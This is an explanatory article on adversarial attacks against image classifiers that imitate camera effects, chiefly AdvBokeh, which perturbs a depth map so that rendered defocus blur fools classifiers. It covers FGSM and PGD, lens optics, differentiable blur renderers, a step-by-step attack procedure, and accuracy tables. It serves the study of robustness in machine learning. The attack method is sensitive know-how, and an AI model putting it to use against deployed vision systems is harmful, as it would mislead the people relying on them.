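# Adversarial examples made with defocus blur and other camera optics effects

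## What is an adversarial example made from defocus blur?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would still get it right. Most research concerns pixel noise, where the attacker adds a faint, often imperceptible pattern to a photograph and an image classifier then names the wrong object. In a smaller body of work, the attacker imitates camera effects instead, adjusting the background blur, the darkening toward the corners or the motion blur until the classifier fails.

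Defocus blur, which photographers call bokeh, is the soft blur that a wide lens opening gives to the out-of-focus parts of a picture. An attacker starts with an all-in-focus image, which is sharp everywhere, and adds the blur by computer. The amount of blur at each pixel depends on a depth map, which gives the distance of the content at that pixel. The attacker can change where the picture blurs and how much by altering the depth map or the settings of the simulated lens.

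Adversarial examples predate modern image classifiers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces early examples to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that following gradients was an effective way to make them for neural networks, and nearly every attack on images since then has built on that method.

### Gradients, norm balls and PGD

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, using a very large number of internal values called parameters. It is trained with a loss, a number that is small when the correct category gets a high probability and large when it does not. For each number the loss depends on, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust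 them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step. They kept only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value and moved every value by the same small amount ε:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

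Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. In their best-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a step of ε = 0.007, about one brightness level of an 8-bit image, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Such tiny changes matter because they all move the model's score in the same direction. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the score moves by about 1,054 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same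 reasoning to apply to them.

One step is crude, since the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x} J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

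The step size is α, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and Π is the projection, which moves any result outside S to the nearest point in S. S is usually a norm ball, which contains every change whose size, as measured by a norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm measures the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.

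For example, a pixel value might start at 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient there is positive, the first step gives 102, whether the gradient is steep or nearly flat. Three more steps in the same direction give 108. A fifth would give 110, which is outside the ball, so the projection returns the value to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step gives 106. The attack updates every other pixel value in the image in the same way at the same time.

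PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their test images were small, either handwritten digits or thumbnails from the CIFAR-10 collection. But *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

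The same procedure can adjust values other than pixels. An attack through defocus blur adjusts the depth map from which a program computes the picture. If small changes in depth produce small changes in the picture, the attacker can extend the gradient calculation back through that program to the depth map.

### White-box attacks and transfer

An attacker needs the classifier itself to compute its gradients. An attack that uses the gradients of the classifier it targets is a white-box attack. NIST defines the term more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. This is a strong assumption, but NIST justifies it on the grounds that a white-box attack tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the classifier's answers.

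An attacker without access to the target's gradients can train or obtain a substitute classifier, make the adversarial example on that with full access, and then submit it to the target. Success on a classifier other than the one the example was made on is called transfer. According to NIST's summary of several studies, transfer happens because separately trained models learn overlapping boundaries between categories.

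Adversarial examples are usually less effective against other classifiers than against the one they were built on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one of them with adversarial examples as a defence. The undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the examples built from its own gradients and 40.9% of those built from the defended network's. The defended network misclassified 19.6% of the examples built from the undefended network's gradients. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classifier supplied the gradients.

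### How a lens turns distance into blur

Defocus blur can be explained with a thin lens, a simplified lens whose thickness is small enough to ignore. The lens focuses light from each point in the scene to a point behind the lens. For any given camera setting, that point falls exactly on the sensor only for objects at one distance, the focal plane. Light from a nearer object converges behind the sensor, and light from a farther one converges in front of it. In both cases, the light from each point lands on the sensor as a small disk, called the circle of confusion. The disk has the shape of the aperture, the opening that lets light through the lens, and optical models usually treat it as round.

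Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, the paper behind the defocus attack AdvBokeh, give the radius of the disk as

$$r = \frac{A}{2} \times \frac{f}{D} \times \frac{|D - P|}{P - f}$$

where

- r is the radius of the circle of confusion on the sensor;
- A is the diameter of the aperture;
- f is the focal length of the lens;
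- D is the distance of the object;
- P is the distance of the focal plane.

An object in the focal plane has D = P, so its radius is zero. Doubling the aperture doubles every disk in the picture.

Consider a 50 mm lens at f/1.8, focused at 2 m. The f-number is the focal length divided by the aperture diameter, so A is 50/1.8, or 27.8 mm. For a point 4 m away the formula gives

$$r = 13.9 \times \frac{50}{4000} \times \frac{2000}{1950} \approx 0.18 \text{ mm}$$

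and the disk is about 0.36 mm wide. On a sensor 36 mm wide, scaled down to the 224 pixels that many classifiers take as input, that comes to about 2.2 pixels. Closing the aperture to f/16 leaves a disk of 0.04 mm, a quarter of a pixel, and the point looks sharp. The same calculation for other distances gives these widths:

| Distance of the point | Disk at f/1.8 | In a 224-pixel image | Disk at f/16 | In a 224-pixel image |
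|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.71 mm | 4.4 pixels | 0.08 mm | 0.5 pixels |
| 2 m (in focus) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | 0.24 mm | 1.5 pixels | 0.03 mm | 0.2 pixels |
| 4 m | 0.36 mm | 2.2 pixels | 0.04 mm | 0.25 pixels |
| 10 m | 0.57 mm | 3.5 pixels | 0.06 mm | 0.4 pixels |
| Very far away | 0.71 mm | 4.4 pixels | 0.08 mm | 0.5 pixels |

Blur behind the subject levels off with distance, and this lens at this setting never spreads a background point over more than 4.4 pixels of the small image. Blur in front of the subject has no such limit. A point at 1 m is already as blurred as the horizon, and closer points are blurrier. Scaling the photograph down also shrinks the blur. The 2.2-pixel disk would cover about 59 pixels in a photograph 6,000 pixels wide, so blur that is striking in the original file can be slight in the image the classifier receives.

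The radius measures how far the light spreads but not how it is distributed within the disk. Optical models describe that distribution with the point spread function, the pattern that a single point of light leaves on the sensor. An ideal lens would produce an evenly lit disk with a hard edge, but diffraction and lens errors soften the edge in real lenses. Huang and colleagues model the pattern as a circular disk multiplied by a Butterworth filter, a smooth weighting function from signal processing. Both the disk and the filter depend on the object's distance.

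When aperture, focal length and focus are fixed, blur depends only on distance, so changing the depth map changes the simulated blur. If the map places a patch of wall at 3 m when it is really 4 m away, the simulated lens spreads each point of the patch over 1.5 pixels instead of 2.2, producing an image that no camera took. Depth maps of the kind that AdvBokeh alters hold values scaled from 0 to 1 rather than distances in metres, but changing them works the same way.

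### Noise adds, blur averages

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, set out the difference between the two kinds of attack in a pair of equations. The usual kind is additive. The adversarial image is the real image plus a separate pattern δ, which the budget keeps small:

$$X_{adv} = X + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

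Blur has no separate pattern. Each new pixel p is a weighted average of the pixels q in its neighbourhood N(p):

$$X_{adv,p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} k_{pq} X_q, \qquad \sum_{q} k_{pq} = 1$$

The weights k form the kernel. A bell-shaped kernel gives the Gaussian blur found in image-editing software, and a disk gives defocus. As long as no weight is negative, each pixel's new value lies between the darkest and brightest values nearby. Unlike noise, blur cannot put a speck on a blank wall, because averaging identical pixels leaves their value unchanged.

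A norm on pixel changes fits the second equation poorly. For example, suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it, and the picture has a vertical edge between a white wall, at 255, and a black door, at 0. A white pixel right at the edge has three black values among its nine, so it drops to 170. This change of 85 levels is more than ten times the budget of 8 in the earlier PGD example, but a viewer notices only a slightly softer edge. The rest of the wall doesn't change. Raising the budget to 85 would allow the blur, but it would also allow specks of 85 levels all over the picture, which any viewer would notice.

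The same mismatch occurs with other image changes. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly tell a very slightly rotated or shifted photograph from the original, even though the distance in pixel values is large. Erasing a few important edges changes the image obviously, but the distance is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states more generally that closeness in a pixel norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Mądry and colleagues had themselves named better measures of perceptual similarity as a task for future research.

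Attacks that imitate a camera therefore limit the parameters of the simulated effect rather than the change to each pixel. Guo and colleagues cap the number of neighbours that may enter each average, an attack through vignetting caps the lens parameters, and AdvBokeh caps the change to the depth map. The important quantity is then the number of values the attacker can set independently, called the degrees of freedom. Additive noise on a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 of them, and a depth map of the same size has 50,176. With a real camera and a fixed scene, the attacker can set only the aperture, the focal length and the focus distance.

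Averaging alone does not make a picture look blurred. In real blur, neighbouring points at the same distance spread in the same way. When Guo and colleagues let their attack choose a different kernel for every pixel, it often fooled classifiers, but the output lost this regularity and resembled additive noise instead of blur.

### Why an attacker would imitate a photograph

An unrestricted attack is one that is not confined to small pixel changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) used the term for large, visible modifications that do not change how a person interprets the image. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It starts with an image that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier labels correctly. The altered version counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if people still give it that label, the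 classifier does not, and people's average rating of how modified it looks stays within a set tolerance of their rating for untouched images from the same source.

The last condition suits blur well because it compares the altered picture with the collection it came from rather than with an ideal photograph. Fazlija and colleagues note that collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, include images with low resolution, uneven lighting and other flaws. A viewer may plainly see that a background is out of focus, but the attack is still disguised if the viewer attributes the blur to the lens.

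Camera effects arouse less suspicion than other visible changes because people expect them in photographs. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *AVA* that vignetting, the gradual darkening of a picture toward its corners, is so common that people take it for part of the photograph and do not think of correcting it. Bokeh is similarly familiar, since photographers seek it out and phones now add it by software. Huang and colleagues contrast it with attacks that bend the image, which are noticeable wherever the scene has straight edges, and with attacks that recolour objects, which can produce a yellow river or a purple tree. The noise in norm-bounded attacks can be invisible, as it was in the panda picture, so Huang and colleagues go too far in dismissing these attacks as obviously noisy. The noise becomes a problem when the allowed perturbation is larger, as is sometimes necessary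 for an attack to transfer to other models.

A second motive for unrestricted attacks is that many defences assume small pixel changes. Some smooth the image before classification, some train the classifier on noisy examples from a norm ball, and some prove that no change within the ball can alter the classifier's answer. An unrestricted attack does not meet that assumption, so the proofs do not cover it.

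Only experiments can show whether viewers accept the result, and researchers have often overestimated how convincing their own attacks are. Fazlija and colleagues showed a total of 346 people images from six unrestricted attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models (a kind of image generator). All six failed the test of imperceptibility. None of them used defocus blur, so the study does not show whether bokeh would pass, but it gives good reason to doubt papers that call their images "natural" without testing them on people.

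Outside the laboratory, attackers already use a much cruder form of blur against classifiers. NIST describes a study in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, without optimising the changes.

### From motion blur to defocus

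Optimised attacks began with motion blur. In 2020 Guo and colleagues published the first attack to tune it against a classifier, treating the main object in the picture as if it had moved during the exposure. Tian and colleagues followed in May 2021 with a vignetting attack that adjusts the parameters of a physical lens model. AdvBokeh, by several of the same researchers, did the same for defocus that year. It has two quite different versions, and results from one do not carry over to the other. The 2021 preprint renders blur with a network called DebsNet, while the 2023 journal paper uses one called CoCNet. Later work has extended to other targets and to the camera hardware. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker places a real lens in front of the camera to falsify distances and tries to limit defocus, which is an unwanted side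 effect. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) uses wrinkle-like distortions to mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that uses a small scratch on the lens or its cover.

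## How is blur rendered so that an attacker can tune it?

To tune blur by gradient, an attacker has to work out how the classifier's loss changes when a single value in the depth map changes. The classifier provides half of the answer, the gradient of the loss J with respect to each pixel of the blurred picture Î. The other half has to come from the renderer, the program that makes that picture from an all-in-focus image and a depth map D. It is the rate at which each pixel p changes with the depth value at each position q. The chain rule multiplies the two and adds up the results over all pixels:

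$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial D_q} = \sum_p \frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat{I}_p}\,\frac{\partial \hat{I}_p}{\partial D_q}$$

A differentiable renderer supplies the second factor. With any other renderer, the attacker would have to change each depth value in turn, render the picture again, run the classifier and note the difference. A 224-by-224 depth map would need 50,176 renderings for a single step. Both versions of AdvBokeh take 50 steps, so one picture would need about 2.5 million renderings.

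Neural networks are differentiable because their training depends on gradients, but conventional blur programs often are not. The standard method of rendering defocus is one example.

### Splitting the picture by distance

In the final version of AdvBokeh, Huang and colleagues start from a layered model of blur. They assume that the camera is focused on the foreground, so only the background needs work:

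1. Split the background into layers, one for each depth value. A mask M_i has the value 1 at pixels that belong to layer i and 0 everywhere else. The layer itself, I_i, contains those pixels on black.
2. Blur each layer with the point spread function H_i for its distance.
3. Blur each mask with the same kernel, and use the softened mask as a weight when adding the layers together.

The result is the sharp image I with each sharp background layer taken out and its blurred version put in:

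$$\hat{I} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ (M_i * H_i) \odot (I_i * H_i) - I_i \Big]$$

The star stands for convolution, which applies the kernel at every pixel, and the circled dot for pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Applied as written, this formula darkens the seams between layers. Suppose a plain wall of brightness 200 runs from one layer into the next, and both layers are blurred with about the same kernel. At the seam, blurring mixes each layer half and half with black, which gives 100, and the softened mask halves that to 50. The two layers then add up to 100 instead of 200. Renderers that follow the layered model closely have to rescale their weights to avoid this.

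For an attacker, the larger problem is that the first step puts each pixel entirely in one layer. If each layer covers a tenth of the depth scale, changing a pixel's depth from 0.42 to 0.43 leaves the picture unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Moving it past 0.5 switches the pixel to another kernel, and that jump has no usable gradient either. The model is also slow. Huang and colleagues note that a picture may need several hundred layers and that distant layers need very large kernels. Their two renderers avoid the hard split between layers in different ways.

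### DebsNet: mixing a sharp and a blurred copy

*AdvBokeh* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) builds the first version of the attack on DebsNet. This version renders bokeh by mixing the sharp photograph with blurred copies of the whole image, called templates, which the program prepares in advance. The depth map determines how much of the sharp image and of each template goes into every pixel.

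To make a template, the program blurs the photograph with a disk. Plain disk blur loses small lights, which in a real photograph spread into bright disks. DebsNet therefore raises the pixel values to the power 2.2 before blurring, which makes them roughly proportional to the amount of light, and reverses this gamma correction afterwards. For example, a disk 37 pixels wide covers about 1,075 pixels. When plain blur spreads a single white pixel, with a value of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over a black background, each pixel in the disk gets a value of 1/1,075. This is about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, so the light disappears. With gamma correction, each pixel gets a value of (1/1,075)^(1/2.2), or 0.042, which is about 11 levels and enough for a faint disk.

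The depth map comes from DeepLens, an older blur-rendering network that also estimates depth from a single photograph. Its values run from about 0 in the background to about 1 in the foreground. Huang and colleagues found that the raw map didn't separate foreground from background enough to produce obvious blur, so they square each value and pass it through an S-shaped curve. Together, these steps turn 0.9 into 0.99 and 0.5 into 0.02.

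A small network φ then predicts the mixing weights from the depth map alone, without seeing the photograph. With T_i for the templates, the blending formula is

$$\hat{I} = W_A \odot (I \odot D) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{B,i} \odot \big(T_i \odot (1 - D)\big)$$

where φ(D) supplies the weight maps W_A and W_B,i. For example, take a pixel with a value of 200 in the sharp image and 120 in the only template, at depth 0.25. If both weights are 1, the result is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140.

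The formula allows any number of templates, but the experiments used only one, made with a disk of size 37. Depth therefore controls the proportions in which the sharp and blurred pictures are mixed, whereas in a real lens it controls the size of the disk. An equal mixture looks like a sharp picture seen through haze, not like a picture with half the blur.

Because the weights depend only on the depth map, changing the map moves the focus. When Huang and colleagues fed the trained network the inverted map, 1 − D, the background became sharp and the foreground blurred. They also propose |M − D|, with M between 0 and 1, for focusing at any distance. As printed, this formula works only when M is 0 or 1. If M is 0.5, an object at depth 0.5 gets the value 0 and the strongest blur. Making it sharp would require 1 − |M − D|. The size of the template separately controls the strength of the blur,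 and they varied it from 13 to 69 with the same trained network.

Depth enters the blending formula twice, directly as D and again through φ, a neural network. The plain attack in the first version changes each depth value by at most 0.0005. With weights near 1, the direct use of D can shift a pixel by at most 0.0005 × 255, or about an eighth of a brightness level. Even if the S-shaped curve multiplies the change by five, roughly its steepest slope, the shift stays below one level. Most of the attack's effect therefore probably comes through φ, whose output can change disproportionately in response to a carefully chosen pattern of tiny changes.

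### CoCNet: five corrections at five scales

CoCNet, the renderer in the final version, makes its own templates. The network receives the photograph and the depth map together and predicts a correction to the sharp image, built from five parts:

$$\hat{I} = I + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \odot U_j\big(S_j(I) * K_j\big)$$

Here

- S_j shrinks the image by a factor of 2^j in each direction;
- K_j is a set of predicted kernels, each 11 by 11, with a separate one for every pixel of the shrunken image;
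- U_j enlarges the result to the original size;
- w_j is a predicted weight map, which determines how much of the template each pixel receives.

Shrinking the image lets small kernels imitate large blur. At half width, a kernel 11 pixels wide covers 22 pixels of the original image, and at the next four scales it covers 44, 88, 176 and 352. A kernel 352 pixels wide has 123,904 values, while the small one has 121 and processes far fewer pixels. But shrinking removes detail. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide is only 32 pixels wide at the smallest scale, so the heaviest blur comes from a very coarse picture.

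CoCNet keeps the basic structure of the layered model, in which each pixel gets its own value plus a correction, but replaces several hundred depth layers with five learned templates. Because every step is smooth or nearly smooth, gradients pass through CoCNet to the depth map.

The corrections must contain negative values to subtract the sharp detail that blur replaces. True blur requires the weights on a pixel's neighbourhood to sum to one, but neither the CoCNet nor the DebsNet formula enforces this. These renderers have learned to behave like blur on ordinary inputs. An altered depth map is not an ordinary input, so in principle it could make them lighten or darken a patch that averaging would leave unchanged.

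Huang and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in CoCNet. First, it renders small spots of light poorly, as do two rival networks they examined. Coarse templates may be part of the reason, and CoCNet also has no counterpart to DebsNet's gamma step. Second, it may blur objects close to the focal plane, which a lens would leave sharp or almost sharp. This matters for experiments on classifiers because the object to be classified is usually in focus. Some of the accuracy that a classifier loses on CoCNet's non-adversarial blur could come from blurring that object.

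### How closely the renderers match real photographs

Both versions trained and tested their renderers on "Everything is Better with Bokeh!" (EBB!), a collection of 4,694 pairs of photographs taken with a Canon camera. Each pair shows a scene once at f/16, with almost everything sharp, and once at f/1.8. The final version used 4,400 pairs for training and 294 for testing, and compared the rendered picture with the real f/1.8 photograph on three measures. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error, in decibels, and SSIM compares local structure. Higher values of both mean a closer match. LPIPS measures the difference between the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures, so lower values mean a closer match.

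| Renderer (final version's results) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Parameters, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyNET | 24.21 | 0.8593 | 0.0693 | 47.5 |
| DMSHN | 24.73 | 0.8619 | 0.0601 | 10.84 |
| MPFNet | 24.74 | 0.8806 | 0.0596 | 6.12 |
| BRViT | 24.76 | 0.8904 | 0.0509 | 123.14 |
| CoCNet without depth map | 24.78 | 0.8604 | 0.0625 | 7.34 |
| CoCNet with depth map | 24.81 | 0.8607 | 0.0624 | 7.61 |
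| CoCNet without depth map or predicted kernels | 24.24 | 0.8507 | 0.0686 | 7.07 |

CoCNet has the highest PSNR by a small margin, but BRViT is clearly better on the other two measures and is 16 times as large. The scores for MPFNet and BRViT come from their own papers. The choice of test images affects the scores. PyNET scored 24.93 in an earlier comparison, which used a version trained on the test images, and 24.21 after Huang and colleagues retrained it without them.

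In the 2021 results, the full DebsNet reached a PSNR of 22.47, between PyNET at 20.10 and DMSHN at 23.25. Its LPIPS of 0.2529 was the worst of the networks compared. PyNET's PSNR differs by four decibels between the two papers, so the figures cannot be used to measure how much better CoCNet is than DebsNet. Huang and colleagues concluded in the first version that none of the three measures works well for bokeh, and relied on judging the pictures by eye.

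Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) agree in *BokehDiff* that the measures are flawed, noting that PSNR is insensitive to blur, and they also find problems in the data. In some EBB! pairs, the sharp photograph is visibly darker than the blurred one or has black borders left over from alignment. After they matched the average brightness, their own renderer's score on the same 294 pairs rose from 23.73 to 24.65. Correcting the data can therefore change the score by far more than the gaps between most of the networks in the table.

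### A depth map the renderer hardly needs

Adding the depth map raises CoCNet's PSNR from 24.78 to 24.81 dB, equivalent to reducing the typical pixel error from about 14.71 brightness levels to 14.66. The predicted kernels raise it by 0.54 dB, eighteen times as much. Huang and colleagues say that depth adds very little, but they kept it as an input because the attack needs something to alter.

A small gain from the depth map does not prove that CoCNet does not use it. DeepLens estimates the map from the same photograph that CoCNet receives, so CoCNet could extract the same information from the photograph alone.

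It is unclear how CoCNet behaves when the depth map and the photograph don't match, because they always matched during training. The network could have reached the same score by relying on the map, on visual cues in the photograph, or on a mixture of the two. An attack introduces a mismatch. If the network relies on the map, changing a depth value has the same effect as moving that part of the scene. Otherwise, the map is a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue, through which an attacker can send patterns that disrupt the renderer. The output may still look like bokeh, but it need not correspond to any arrangement of objects in front of a lens.

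DebsNet is easier to interpret on this point because its weights depend only on depth and the inverted map moved the focus. The final version reports no equivalent test for CoCNet. Giving CoCNet the depth map of a different photograph and checking whether the blur changes to match would largely settle the question.

### Later renderers and their lens controls

EBB! contains only one wide aperture, so a network trained on it learns the look of one lens at one setting. CoCNet has no input for aperture or focus distance. Many later renderers do have such controls:

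| Renderer | What the user sets | Depth map |
|---|---|---|
| DebsNet (2021) | Size of the blur template | Required |
| BokehMe (2022) | Blur size, focal plane, aperture shape | Required |
| CoCNet (2023) | Nothing besides the depth map | Optional |
| Dr.Bokeh (2023) | Focal plane, blur radius, lens shape | Required |
| Bokehlicious (2025) | f-number | Not used |
| BokehDiff (2025) | Focal plane, aperture | Required |

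*BokehMe* (Peng, Cao and colleagues, 2022) combines a conventional renderer with a neural one that corrects its errors. *BokehMe* and several of its successors work from disparity, the reciprocal of distance. Like *BokehMe*, *Variable Aperture Bokeh Rendering via Customized Focal Plane Guidance* (2024) lets the user choose the focal plane and the target aperture.

The design of *Dr.Bokeh* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to what a physically faithful attack would need. It computes the blur radius from the lens size, the focal length and the two distances, and uses no trained network in the rendering step. It also models occlusion, so a sharp foreground object blocks light from behind it, while a blurred one becomes partly transparent at its edges. Many simpler programs ignore this, and background colours bleed over the subject.

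Two parts of that calculation are hard switches, which have the same problem as the layer masks. A neighbouring pixel is either inside the circle of confusion or outside it, and an object either blocks the light or does not. Sheng and colleagues replaced both switches with smooth curves and derived the gradients with respect to the image, the disparity and the transparency of each layer. The curves are almost flat at both ends, so at first the gradient vanished for large depth values and the optimisation stalled. The team fixed this by letting a small gradient through at the flat ends. The forward pass takes 19 milliseconds for a 256-by-256 image with two layers, so the forward passes for 50 attack steps would take about one second.

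Sheng and colleagues applied the gradients to depth from defocus, which means finding the depth map that best explains a blurred photograph. An attack would run the same calculation but search for the depth map that most raises a classifier's loss. It would still need other networks to find the main object and fill in the background hidden behind it.

The evidence on Dr.Bokeh's picture quality is mixed. It had the best PSNR on a synthetic test that Sheng and colleagues built, with 38.73 compared with 37.77 for BokehMe. Zhu and colleagues measured 22.65 for Dr.Bokeh and 38.80 for BokehMe on the hardest level of a synthetic test from the makers of BokehMe. They attribute Dr.Bokeh's low score to complicated scenes that do not separate cleanly into layers.

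*Bokehlicious* (Seizinger, Vasluianu and colleagues, 2025) renders blur without a depth map. Its network takes a photograph and a single number for the aperture, and was trained on RealBokeh, 23,000 image pairs covering 4,400 scenes, taken with a real zoom lens at apertures from f/2.0 to f/20. The aperture is a real lens parameter, but it gives an attacker little to tune. That range has only 21 standard settings, a third of a stop apart, so an attacker could render all of them and keep the most damaging one without computing a gradient.

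Depth still helps modestly in newer systems. *The First Controllable Bokeh Rendering Challenge at NTIRE 2026* (Seizinger, Vasluianu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which most of the eight teams extended Bokehlicious. The team with the highest PSNR added an estimated depth map and averaged several renderings of each picture, reaching 31.06, against 30.51 for the original Bokehlicious. A team that only averaged renderings, with no depth map, reached 30.79. Four photography experts rated the depth-assisted pictures slightly below those from the original network, at 7.49 against 7.56 on a ten-point scale.

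The other main approach uses diffusion models, which normally generate pictures by removing noise in many steps. BokehDiff needs only one step. It takes a disparity map, the disparity of the focal plane and an aperture value, and limits each point's spread to its circle of confusion. That limit has a softened edge, so gradients can pass through it, but they can't pass through the test for blocked light, which is a yes-or-no comparison. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately damaged the disparity maps by growing or shrinking their regions, BokehDiff's quality fell less than that of BokehMe or Dr.Bokeh. A renderer that corrects mistakes in its depth map might also undo some of an attacker's changes, though resistance to crude errors is weak evidence of resistance to optimised ones.

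The other diffusion and related systems offer different controls. *Towards Photorealistic and Efficient Bokeh Rendering via Diffusion Framework* (2026) guides the blur with a map of how far out of focus each pixel should be, and is meant for low-quality zoomed photographs from phones. *BokehFlow* (2025) needs only the all-in-focus image. *Bokeh Diffusion* (2025) adds a numerical blur setting to a text-to-image generator, so a user can request a corgi in a garden at "bokeh 12". According to Zhu and colleagues, diffusion models in general tend to alter a picture's content along with its blur. This is a drawback of using such a generator to attack a given photograph, because if the classifier's answer changes, the blur may not be the cause.

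## How does changing the depth map fool a classifier?

The plain form of AdvBokeh is called gda, short for gradient-based attack. It is projected gradient descent with the depth map in place of the image. Huang and colleagues keep the photograph, the renderer and the classifier fixed, and search for a small change δ to the depth map D that makes the classifier's loss on the rendered picture as large as possible:

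$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(C(R(I,\, D+\delta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here, I is the all-in-focus image, R the renderer, C the classifier and y the correct label. The budget ε now limits the change to each depth value. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

### The attack step by step

1. Estimate the depth map of the photograph, and freeze the renderer and the classifier so that neither changes during the attack.
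2. Render the blurred picture from the photograph and the current depth map.
3. Run the classifier on the picture and compute the loss for the correct label.
4. Send the gradient back through the classifier to the picture, and from there through the renderer to the depth map.
5. Move every depth value by the same small step, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit.
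7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until they have run 50 times, then render the final picture.

Each round requires one forward and one backward pass through both networks. With a budget of 0.0003, a step has to be at least 0.000006 for a depth value to reach its limit in 50 rounds.

In DebsNet's mixture of a sharp and a blurred copy, a higher depth value gives the sharp copy a larger share. The pixel in the earlier example has a value of 200 in the sharp copy and 120 in the blurred one. If the classifier's loss rises when this pixel gets darker, the attack lowers the depth value, which moves the pixel toward 120. In a colour picture, the same depth value controls red, green and blue together, so the direct mixture only lets the attacker move a pixel between its sharp colour and its blurred colour.

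### Why noise in the depth map does not look like noise

The altered depth map is noisy because neighbouring values can move in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues argue that rendering turns this noise into inconspicuous blur, whereas noise added directly to the finished picture would make the bokeh less smooth.

In the direct mixture, if both mixing weights are 1, changing a depth value by δ changes the pixel by δ times the difference between its sharp and blurred values. On a plain wall the two values are equal, so changing the depth has no effect there. It has the most effect at edges and in fine texture, where a viewer is least likely to notice small irregularities.

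But the mixing weights can change too, because a neural network computes them from the depth map. Suppose a pixel on the plain wall has the value 200 in both copies and a depth of 0.25. If the weight on the blurred copy rises by 0.01, the pixel brightens by 200 × 0.75 × 0.01, or 1.5 levels. If the weight at the neighbouring pixel falls by the same amount, that pixel darkens by 1.5 levels, and the wall now has a faint speckle. The picture stays free of noise only if the network produces smoothly varying weights even when the depth map doesn't vary smoothly.

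### Accuracy on sharp, blurred and attacked pictures

Both versions test the attack on NeurIPS-2017 DEV, a set of 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a competition in adversarial attacks and defences. The targets are ResNet50, VGG, DenseNet and MobileNetV2, four undefended convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2018. The attacks are white-box. The table gives the share of images that each network classifies correctly.

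| Classifier | Sharp image | First version (2021), natural blur | First version, gda | Final version (2023), natural blur | Final version, gda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.923 | 0.638 | 0.015 | 0.864 | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.890 | 0.577 | 0.016 | 0.807 | 0.045 |
| DenseNet | 0.946 | 0.676 | 0.008 | 0.885 | 0.048 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.885 | 0.565 | 0.004 | 0.797 | 0.024 |

The natural-blur columns separate the accuracy lost to ordinary rendered blur from the further loss caused by the attack. In the final version, blur alone lowers ResNet50's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, and the attack lowers it by another 81.8. In the first version, the drops are 28.5 and 62.3 points. Averaged over the four classifiers, the drops from blur and from the attack are 7.3 and 79.8 points in the final version, and 29.7 and 60.3 points in the first.

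The first version therefore looks stronger partly because its renderer had already caused much of the drop in accuracy. ResNet50 misclassified more than a third of the DebsNet pictures before the attack. The two attacks are similar when measured against the accuracy left after natural blur. For ResNet50, the first version removes 97.6% of that remaining accuracy and the final version removes 94.7%.

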